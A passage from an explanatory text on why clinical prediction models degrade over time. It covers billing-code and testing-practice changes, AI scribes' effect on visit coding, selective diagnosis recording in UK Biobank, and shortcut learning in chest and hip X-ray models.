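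Logistic regression decayed about as much with the codes (0.080) as without them (0.082), so the codes explain none of its decay. Yang and colleagues call the switch a major cause of degradation in the Epic-style models, but their figures support that only for the neural network.

They do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the two models handle empty inputs differently. In a logistic regression, an input that is empty for every patient adds nothing to any score, so it affects the ranking only through the loss of its information. A neural network combines its inputs, so an empty one can also change how the others affect the score. Lost information cannot fully explain the network's results, because by 2017–2019 it did much worse than the version that had never had the codes.

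Some of the remaining decay probably came from the label, which was not a billing code. The researchers dated sepsis by a worsening of organ function around the time staff ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a lab test for microbes. Over the years, staff took fewer cultures in the first ten hours of a stay, mostly during the day. Screening swabs for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86% and blood cultures by 16%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay, while antibiotic use changed little. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's mergers and partnerships might have changed its patients and practices, so part of the delay could be real.

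Vital signs were more reliable inputs, at least for the neural network, whose score fell by only 0.016 with Dascena's inputs. None of these scores comes from the commercial products themselves, and a hospital could have avoided some of the decline by retraining its model after the switch.

### A thousand prediction tasks from insurance claims

One hospital and one disease provide limited evidence of how often this happens. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It covered 242 outcomes: 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Each model used the past 30 days of a patient's claims to predict whether an outcome would occur in the next three months. Pairing outcomes with years from 2015 to 2020 gave 1,010 prediction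 tasks.

For each task, the researchers trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on held-out patients from the current year. They counted a shift if the newer model was better by a statistically significant margin of more than 0.01:

AUROC<sub>t</sub>(f<sub>t</sub>) − AUROC<sub>t</sub>(f<sub>t−1</sub>) > 0.01

Here f<sub>t</sub> is the model trained on year t, and the subscript on AUROC is the year of the test patients.

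Ji and colleagues also tried a more obvious test, which checks whether the old model's score drops from one year to the next. It flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them training a new model brought no measurable improvement. It also missed 61 tasks that the main test caught. One of these was colonoscopy in 2020, where the 2019 model scored higher than it had in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored higher still.

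The main test detected a shift across the whole population in 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%). The researchers then trained a decision tree for each task to find patients for whom the old model did worse, and repeated the test within that group. They found a shift in at least one group in 93.0% of tasks.

The second figure needs careful reading because the tree, which looks for groups in which the old model fails, may use the outcome to define them. In an example from Ji and colleagues, cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, and the affected group is people aged 45 to 50 who go on to receive a cancer diagnosis. Nobody can identify those people in advance. A hospital can conclude that last year's model probably fails for some group of patients, but it could not use such a group to decide which new patients need a different model.

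Changes in coding caused only some of the 98 shifts. Sixty-two of the 98 occurred in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care. Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of those came from changes in recording.

The clearest recording change involved estimated kidney function, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. Between 2017 and 2018, the laboratories in the data switched formulas, and the database stored the results of the two formulas as separate items. A model trained in 2017 to predict a low result under the old formula could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function in 2018 and still be marked wrong, because the laboratory had filed the result under the new formula. When Ji and colleagues merged the six versions of the outcome, its frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and the 2017 and 2018 models both scored about 0.91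 on 2018 patients. This fix resembles the expert grouping that restored the performance of the Boston mortality models.

A payment change in 2019 was harder to correct for. Inpatient consultations, in which a specialist sees another doctor's patient, fell from 0.52% to 0.35% of cases overall and from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Medicare ending its payment for such consultations, which affected heart-failure patients most because many are on Medicare. Heart failure went from a good predictor of a consultation to a poor one, although the disease had not changed. The claims data do not show whether specialists stopped seeing these patients or billed the visits under other codes.

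In 2020 the researchers could distinguish changes in illness from changes in care by comparing diagnoses with prescriptions. Claims for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol fell, while prescriptions for drugs that mainly treat these conditions rose. Most likely, people were as ill as before but were skipping routine visits. A model that treated the missing claims as a sign of better health would have been wrong about these people, much as it would be about people with undiagnosed disease.

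### AI tools that write the notes

Hospitals' codes can now also change because of *AI scribes*, software that listens to medical visits and drafts the notes. The US Government Accountability Office report *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

American clinics bill an office visit at a level that reflects its complexity, with level 5 the highest. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* explains that doctors often finish their notes hours later and forget part of what they discussed. They cannot bill for what they leave out, and an AI scribe leaves out less. Some scribes also suggest codes that a doctor might not have added, according to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research company.

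Fuller notes alone may raise the billed level of a visit, even without coding software. Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding* describes an eight-week pilot of the company's scribe, without a coding assistant, at University of Toledo Health. Among established patients, level 4 visits rose from 41% to 45% and level 5 visits from 3% to 5%. The pilot was short and reported by the vendor, so it is weak evidence that fuller notes caused the increase.

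Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. Advisory Board cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which doctors with a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year. One health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, according to a Peterson Health Technology Institute report covered in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). Extra revenue is a poor measure of changes in coding, because doctors who spend less time on notes may also see more patients.

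Insurers and hospitals disagree about what the higher bills mean. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reported a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that linked AI-assisted coding to $942 million in added costs through 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). One diagnosis the insurers examined was anaemia after major bowel surgery. They found no matching change in treatment, and noted that software can easily detect a diagnosis that rests on a single laboratory value. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* gave a separate estimate of about $2.3 billion, most of it for outpatient care.

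The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Ageing would explain a slow rise better than the sharp one the insurers describe. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (2026) reports that companies selling the tools blame the billing system.

Billing intensity has fairly clearly risen at hospitals that use AI scribes, but it is much less clear how much of the increase the scribes caused. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift towards higher-level visits at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024, but concluded that better rule-based documentation probably explained it. The additional codes are also not necessarily false, because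 a scribe may record real conditions that doctors used to leave out.

Accurate new codes can cause a predictive model as much trouble as inflated ones, because both change the relation between illness and code. A scribe is an unusually direct confounder because they can change the wording of the note and the codes on the bill at the same visit. In the invented hospital, the note template and the generous coding arrived together by chance. A model that reads notes could learn that the scribe's style predicts more diagnoses. The billing studies measured claims and payments, so they did not test for this.

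Insurers have started to respond. According to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 visits by one level since October 2025, unless the notes clearly support the higher level. The same visit can now be a level 4 in the clinic's records and a level 3 in the insurer's, so models trained on the two sets of records would learn different labels for it.

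## Which tests are ordered and which diagnoses are recorded

Medical coders take diagnoses from doctors' notes, and doctors can note only what someone has looked for. If nobody orders a blood test for a patient with failing kidneys, the record looks the same as that of an untested patient with healthy kidneys. Clinicians order tests because of symptoms, earlier diagnoses or local routine, or because the patient happened to come in. Their choices affect both a model's inputs and the diagnoses it learns to predict.

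### A normal blood count at 4 am

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much these choices reveal about patients. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

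They first looked only at whether a patient had had a given test, ignoring the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, such as cholesterol tests, were associated with better survival, and doctors order many of them at routine check-ups.

The researchers then compared two small models for predicting survival from each test. One used the result and whether it was abnormally high or low. The other used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 of the 210 tests, at least one of the two sets of inputs predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%).

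For example, among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their counts were abnormal: 93.0% survived with a low count and 91.4% with a high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for patients who seem well. Early-morning tests are also more common among patients staying in hospital, but this explained only part of the difference in survival.

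The 68% comes from deliberately simple models that used one kind of test at a time, so it is weak evidence of how much timing would add to a model that uses the whole record. Some blood values also vary through the day for biological reasons.

The timing of a test can be a useful input, since an order at 4 am may reflect a doctor's judgement that appears nowhere else in the record. But its usefulness depends on local habits. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, a test at that hour would no longer suggest that a doctor was worried, and a model that relied on it would overestimate the risk to patients whose tests were routine. Agniel and colleagues advise updating such models as practice changes. The Boston mortality models that failed in 2008 also used inputs of this kind, including the time since staff last took each measurement.

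### Blood tests for everyone

Hospital records contain no test results for patients who were never tested. UK Biobank, a research study of about 500,000 British volunteers, tested participants' blood when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, without any doctor deciding who needed it. Its data can therefore show what those tests would have found in people whose doctors never ordered them.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those assays with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They looked for values beyond the usual diagnostic thresholds for diabetes (HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months), chronic kidney disease (low values on two estimates of kidney function) and anaemia (haemoglobin).

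Of the 6,663 people with a value in the diabetes range, 19% had no recorded diagnosis or treatment for diabetes. The equivalent figures were 32% of the 1,967 people with a value in the kidney disease range and 62% of the 7,600 with a value in the anaemia range. Within five years, 81% of the unrecorded diabetes group had a record of the condition, compared with 55% for kidney disease and 31% for anaemia.

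A lack of testing only partly explained the missing diagnoses. Family doctors retested most of these people, and the results were often abnormal. In the year after a first abnormal result, 81% of the diabetes group had a diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with only 37% of the kidney group and 38% of the anaemia group.

Recording was also selective. Using facts such as age and recent contacts with a doctor, Jeong and colleagues could predict which people with blood test results in the disease range already had a recorded diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anaemia. This is partly because people see doctors regularly after a diagnosis such as diabetes. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in the most deprived participants and in non-white participants, and differences in severity did not explain this.

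A formula shows why selective recording matters more than incomplete recording. As before, D is the disease, Y the recorded diagnosis and X the rest of the record. If nobody without the disease receives the diagnosis, then

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) · P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X)

A model trained on recorded diagnoses estimates the chance that a person has a disease multiplied by the chance that the disease, if present, is recorded. If the chance of recording were the same for everyone, the model's probabilities would be too low but its ranking would be right. But suppose one person has a 20% chance of disease and doctors would record it 30% of the time, while another has a 10% chance and doctors would record it 80% of the time. The model gives the first person 6% and the second 8%, so it ranks the person less likely to have the disease higher.

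### Models trained on diagnoses and on blood

Jeong and colleagues tested the consequences for *case finding*, which means choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. Their models used demographic data, visits and medical codes from before enrolment, but not the assays or the codes for the corresponding laboratory tests. They mainly used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

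The researchers trained three models. One learned to predict who already had the diagnosis on record. The other two trained only on people without a recorded diagnosis. Of these, one learned to predict who would be diagnosed or treated within five years, and the other learned to predict whose blood was in the disease range at enrolment. The researchers then scored new people with no record of the condition. The table shows how many cases each model would find per 1,000 tests if doctors tested the 10% of people with the highest scores. The last two columns give AUROC against two different outcomes.

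| Condition | Model trained on | Cases per 1,000 tests | AUROC, blood at enrolment | AUROC, diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Existing diagnoses | 15.2 | 0.606 | 0.664 |
| Diabetes | Later diagnoses | 20.8 | 0.677 | 0.720 |
| Diabetes | Blood assays | 20.5 | 0.680 | 0.692 |
| Kidney disease | Existing diagnoses | 13.2 | 0.743 | 0.723 |
| Kidney disease | Later diagnoses | 15.5 | 0.796 | 0.760 |
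| Kidney disease | Blood assays | 17.1 | 0.818 | 0.727 |
| Anaemia | Existing diagnoses | 64.7 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Anaemia | Later diagnoses | 67.7 | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| Anaemia | Blood assays | 91.6 | 0.710 | 0.634 |

The model trained on existing diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than the model trained on assays. Finding one case of anaemia took 15 tests with the diagnosis-trained model, 11 with the assay-trained model and 33 with random testing.

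The label explains only part of that gap, because the model trained on existing diagnoses also learned from a different set of people, including those already diagnosed. In a cleaner comparison, Jeong and colleagues kept everyone in the training data and counted people as positive if they had either a diagnosis or blood test results in the disease range. The model trained on diagnoses alone found 8–20% fewer cases than the model trained on this broader label.

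For diabetes, the gap between the two models came entirely from non-white participants. Among those without a recorded diagnosis, the assay model selected 74% for testing and found 89% of the cases, while the model trained on existing diagnoses selected 26% and found 32%. Among white participants, the two models found the same share of cases. The assay measures HbA1c, which may be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people at the same blood sugar, so some of the additional cases may not reflect more diabetes.

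### A test set with the same bias

Most hospitals have no assays for untested patients, so a developer there could only evaluate models against later diagnoses, as in the last column of the table. For anaemia, that column ranks the models in the wrong order. The model trained on later diagnoses scores 0.06 higher than the assay model when both are evaluated against later diagnoses, but 0.08 lower against haemoglobin at enrolment. A developer who chose it over the assay model would find 26% fewer cases.

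The two outcomes mostly identify different people. About seven in ten of those with unrecorded low haemoglobin had no anaemia diagnosis or treatment recorded within five years, so a model predicting later diagnoses is penalised for ranking them highly. By the study's counts, only about 15% of the people who did have a diagnosis or treatment recorded in that time had low haemoglobin at enrolment. Many of the others presumably became anaemic later. The model trained on later diagnoses may well be good at forecasting those cases, but it is worse at finding people who are already anaemic.

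Both the training label and the test outcome depend on who sees a doctor and what the doctor writes down. A random split cannot expose this bias, and neither can a temporal split if those habits continue. The problem was small for diabetes because doctors recorded most cases within a few years. Jeong and colleagues also point to a sepsis model that did much worse when tested on data from before treatment began, so some of its accuracy came from clinicians having already recognised the disease.

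A single low haemoglobin measurement does not amount to a diagnosis of anaemia, however. UK Biobank measured some participants again in 2012–2013, and of the 452 who had previously had low haemoglobin and still had no record of anaemia, only 26% were still below the threshold. Doctors may also have reasonably decided that a borderline value needed no diagnosis, and more than half of the anaemia group were within 0.5 grams per decilitre of the threshold. But the gap between the models grew under a stricter threshold, when it should have shrunk if borderline values explained it. With the threshold at 11 grams per decilitre, the model trained on existing diagnoses found 48% fewer cases than the assay model.

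The participants were also healthier and less deprived than the British population, so the shares without a record may differ elsewhere.

### When testing policy changes

Jeong and colleagues studied selective recording within one period and did not follow a model across a dated change of practice. The formula suggests that a new testing policy would change the chance that a sick person's disease is recorded, while the disease itself stays the same. A model trained earlier would predict too few diagnoses if testing expanded. It would also keep recommending tests for the kinds of people whom doctors used to diagnose.

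In 2009, in the middle of UK Biobank's enrolment, England launched the NHS Health Check for adults aged 40 to 74 without certain known conditions. According to *The NHS Health Check in England*, an evaluation of the first four years, doctors recorded kidney function for 27.5% of people who had the check and 11.0% of those who did not. They then newly diagnosed diabetes in 0.9% of people who had the check and 0.4% of those who did not. Some of these differences may come from who chose to attend.

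*NHS Health Check attendance is associated with reduced multiorgan disease risk* (McCracken, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2024) matched 48,602 UK Biobank participants who had the check with similar people who had not. In the first two years, those who had the check received more diagnoses of kidney disease, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, but in the longer term they had less disease in every organ system studied. A model could therefore learn that a health check raises the risk of kidney disease, when it mainly brings the diagnosis forward. Uptake varied by place, from over 40% of participants around Birmingham, Manchester and Newcastle to 8.2% in Scotland, so a model could use region as a substitute for the check.

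Wider testing also makes the presence of a test weaker evidence of disease. In the evaluation, 2.7% of fasting glucose tests in people who had the check were in the diabetes range, compared with nearly 4% in everyone else. *Trends in serum creatinine testing in Oxfordshire, UK, 1993–2013* similarly found that after 2005, doctors kept ordering more kidney tests, but the number with results in the disease range levelled off or fell. A model that had learned to treat a kidney test as a sign of disease would have produced more and more false positives.

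Testing and recording can also decline. In 2016 Scotland stopped paying family doctors for meeting quality targets, while England continued. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that recorded care fell on 12 of 16 measures within a year, relative to England. The share of patients with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan fell by 31 percentage points. Blood-pressure control also appeared to worsen, but that measure requires a recent reading below a set limit, so patients with no recent reading count the same as those with high blood pressure. A model trained on these outcomes could treat missing measurements as poor health.

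Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, considered two settings that differ only in how often values go unrecorded. If the data show which values are missing, a model builder can treat the change as an ordinary shift in the inputs. Otherwise, the best linear model from the first setting can do arbitrarily worse in the second than a model that always predicts the average. Zhou and colleagues also derived a simple adjustment for linear models, but it assumes that values go missing at random, and clinicians' choice of tests violates that assumption.

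### Correcting for unequal testing

One remedy is to estimate the chance that a sick person's disease is recorded and correct for it. When Jeong and colleagues tried this with logistic regression, the number of anaemia cases found per 1,000 tests rose from 56.8 to 74.1, about the same as when they trained on assays (73.3). But they needed assays to estimate that chance, and a hospital that has assays can train on them directly. When they used assays from only a tenth of the training participants, direct training still did as well as the correction for diabetes and kidney disease, and better for anaemia.

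Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, propose a method that needs no such assays. It uses a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a process that nobody observes directly through the traces it leaves. Here the hidden process is the patient's kidney disease, which is absent, early or late in each six-month period. The visible trace is a negative test, a diagnosis at an early or late stage, or no test at all. The probability of a patient's test history is a sum over every course the disease could have taken:

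P(tests) = Σ<sub>stages</sub> P(stages) · P(tests | stages)

The fitting procedure searches for the rates of disease, progression and testing that make the observed histories most probable. Much of the information comes from the stage at diagnosis. If doctors usually find the disease late in one group, they probably test that group rarely.

The fitted model then estimates who would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group. In the kidney study, this group was white men with diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease who lived outside the most deprived areas. The method adds diagnoses for some undiagnosed people in other groups, and an ordinary prediction model trains on the completed data. These data keep the differences in disease between groups but should no longer reflect differences in testing.

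This works only under strong assumptions. The disease must never improve, and its next stage must depend only on its current one. Tests must always be right. Early disease must become late disease at the same rate in everyone, because otherwise a group whose disease progresses quickly would look like one that doctors rarely test. Testing rates can depend on a person's group and stage but must stay constant over time, and doctors must test people with late disease at the same rate in every group.

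In simulated data that met these assumptions, the under-tested group would have had 1.34 times as many diagnoses as a standard model predicted if doctors had tested both groups equally. The correction lowered this ratio to 1.01. When the simulated test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio was still 1.20 after correction, and the method estimated the chance of moving from early to late disease at 0.65 per time step, when the true value was 0.10. When disease progressed faster in the under-tested group than in the other group, the method overcorrected and the ratio fell to 0.90.

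Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the correction to 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Participants with diabetes had about ten times the odds of having a urine test for kidney disease in any six-month period. Among those without diabetes, the correction reduced the ratio of observed to predicted diagnoses from 1.55 to 1.01. AUROC stayed at 0.73, so the correction changed the predicted probabilities but hardly changed how participants ranked by risk.

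The figure of 1.01 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "observed" diagnoses include those that the hidden Markov model filled in. The result shows that the prediction model's output matches that of the hidden Markov model, which could be wrong about who was ill. The blood assays that Jeong and colleagues used would provide an independent check, at least for disease already present at enrolment.

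The assumption of constant testing is also doubtful for these years. The Oxfordshire study found that urine testing rose around 2009–2010, when family doctors began to receive payments tied to it, and *Chronic kidney disease*, a review of British primary care, reports that such testing fell after the kidney payments ended. If a model holds the testing rate fixed, the rise in testing could appear in its estimates as an increase in disease. Letting the rate vary by calendar year would be more realistic, but the model would then have to distinguish an increase in illness from an increase in testing using the same test histories.

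## X-ray machines and hospital departments

X-rays, like diagnosis codes and test orders, depend on hospital practice as well as on the patient. Every machine processes its images in its own way, technicians add markers, and hospitals use different machines for different patients. Portable scanners, for example, often go to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department. An image that reveals which machine took it therefore also reveals something about the patient's likely condition.

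### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays at one hospital system also work at another. They used 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Their models were convolutional neural networks, which build up a description of an image from small local patterns. They trained one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each model's AUROC on test images.

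| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared each model's score at the hospital that supplied its training data with its score at an outside hospital. The outside score was significantly lower in three of the five comparisons: the NIH model at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model at NIH, and the joint NIH–Mount Sinai model at Indiana. The two single-hospital models showed no significant drop at Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images had pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

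The joint model reached an AUROC of 0.931, but its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals, since within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained there alone. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. AUROC compares pairs of positive and negative images, and by the counts in the full dataset, about 73% of those pairs have a positive from Mount Sinai and a negative from NIH. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861.

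The joint model also had the highest score at Indiana, although the margin of error is wide because there were so few cases. Pooling the data made the model's internal score a poor predictor of its performance on outside patients, but did not clearly make the model worse for them.

Calibration transferred much less well than ranking. Zech and colleagues reported calibration slopes, which equal 1 when observed rates rise in step with predicted probabilities. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

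Some of the difference in pneumonia rates was real, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners on inpatient wards. Some of it came from labelling, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospital affected both the image and the label, as the practice regime did in the invented hospital.

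### Recognising the hospital and the department

The researchers next trained a network to identify the hospital system each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which often differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital system from parts of the image without the token. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or file compression could leave traces across the whole image.

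Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network distinguished all 5,805 inpatient test images from all 449 emergency ones. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the department could help a model predict pneumonia. The researchers found the reason for the network's accuracy only after looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

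To test whether models exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
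| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the model did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates became more unequal, its internal score rose because the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis. In the most unequal datasets, the hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76. The scores at Indiana fell, but their margins of error overlap, so the experiment is stronger evidence that unequal rates inflate the internal score than that they worsen the model's performance elsewhere.

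Testing a model at an outside hospital is not a complete safeguard either. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, pass a test at any hospital that uses this treatment, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* likewise warns that a shortcut may work on both internal and external test sets.

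### Hip fractures after matching

Some of the same researchers then asked how much of its accuracy a model would keep if such clues stopped being informative. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai between 2008 and 2016, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The researchers trained separate models to predict fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about hospital processes, including the scanner, the department, the technician, the radiation dose and the waiting time.

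All 20 models did better than chance. AUROC was 1.00 for distinguishing the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. For fracture itself, it was 0.78. Predictions from the image also accounted for 39% of the variation in the year of the scan.

The process variables alone predicted fracture better than the image did, at 0.89, and adding the image brought no improvement. This does not show whether the image model used those variables, so the researchers tested that by *matching* the test set. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and paired each with a fracture-free image that was as similar as possible on a chosen list of variables. Matching on the scanner, for instance, makes each scanner about equally common in both groups, so the scanner no longer helps to separate them.

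| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last score is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, had revealed almost none of the confounding. The loss is hard to divide between patient characteristics and hospital processes, because matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. The drop to 0.67 may therefore include some of the scanner's effect.

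The model's design made this dependence likely. Badgeley and colleagues took a network already trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and reduced the network's output to its ten largest patterns of variation. The scanner model best predicted eight of the ten. A faint fracture line was unlikely to affect these patterns, and only 572 training images showed a fracture.

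A better hip fracture detector, built by William Gale and colleagues using X-rays of emergency patients in Adelaide, passed the same kind of test, scoring 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched comparison images. It first located the hip joint, then examined that area at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It also had about twice as many training images, and some of its labels had been checked by hand. Because it differed from the earlier model in all these ways at once, nobody can tell which difference made it robust. The Adelaide data also offered fewer variables to match on. Still, a model does not have to rely on the traces a scanner leaves in an image.

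Even an accurate prediction can mislead if it draws on clues the doctor already has. A radiologist who knows that a patient fell may count the fall twice, once directly and once through the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. The combination reached 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

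### Refried beans as a negative control

Matching works only for recorded variables. Another approach is a *negative control*, an outcome that the input cannot plausibly reveal. If a model predicts it anyway, the data must contain something else that is correlated with that outcome.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays (Medical Economics, *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*) from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research study. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Radiologists do not believe that a knee X-ray shows either habit. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the models relied on differences such as the X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could also learn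 to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already shown that a network could identify the clinical centre where a knee X-ray from this study was taken with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between centres, and eating habits presumably did too. If so, a network that identifies the centre can predict bean consumption better than chance without any information from the bone.

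Attempts to remove the clues had little success. According to Hill, a model prevented from learning one clue would learn another that it had previously ignored. This is expected when the clues are redundant. Regimes enter the prediction formula through P(r | X), the probability of a regime given the whole input. If a researcher crops out the site marker, the contrast of the image may identify the site almost as well, in which case the probability hardly changes. The Mount Sinai team had seen the same redundancy, since many image regions could each be used to identify the hospital.

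A negative control also needs an outcome with no hidden link to the body. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that a network could predict a patient's type of insurance from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.70. The network focused on the edges of bones and on joints, which suggests that it was estimating age rather than relying purely on a shortcut. Beer has a similar weakness as a control, because men and women may differ in both how much they drink and how their knees look. The result for beans or beer therefore shows that a model can score well without a medical reason, but it does not identify which clue the model used or measure how much a shortcut contributes when a model predicts a real diagnosis.

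*Mask of Truth* describes a different control, which hides parts of an image and checks whether the model still performs. The study found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the scores showed no sign of one in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. It warns that a model may look at the right region but use the wrong feature there.

### The machine or the hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients and doctors as well as their machines, and most comparisons between hospitals change all of these at once. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) could partly separate the effect of the machines from the other differences. Its two hospitals, both in northern Spain, used the same model of Fujifilm X-ray machine, and the second also had machines from Carestream and General Electric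 (GE).

The researchers trained a network to recognise COVID-19 using 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital. They then tested it on four sets of 94 images, each differing a little more from the training images. The losses are in AUROC, relative to new Fujifilm images from the first hospital.

| Test images | What differed from training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital, Fujifilm | Hospital | 0.098 |
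| Second hospital, Carestream | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, GE | Hospital, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

A *response function* determines how a machine turns the X-rays that reach its detector into pixel values. It is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the GE machine. The network performed no better than chance on GE images. About 70% of the loss in performance (0.237 of 0.335) appeared between machines within the second hospital, so the device seems to have mattered more than the institution.

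The finer division is less certain. Only one machine had a linear response, and it may have differed from the Carestream machine in other ways. The test sets were small and contained different patients. The 0.098 attributed to the hospital could also include the effect of differences in how the two hospitals set up the same model of Fujifilm machine.

When the researchers grouped the test images by the network's internal features, they got one group for each manufacturer. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals fell into the same group, while images with and without COVID-19 did not form separate groups. Cropping the images to their centres, which removed any metal tokens, gave the same result.

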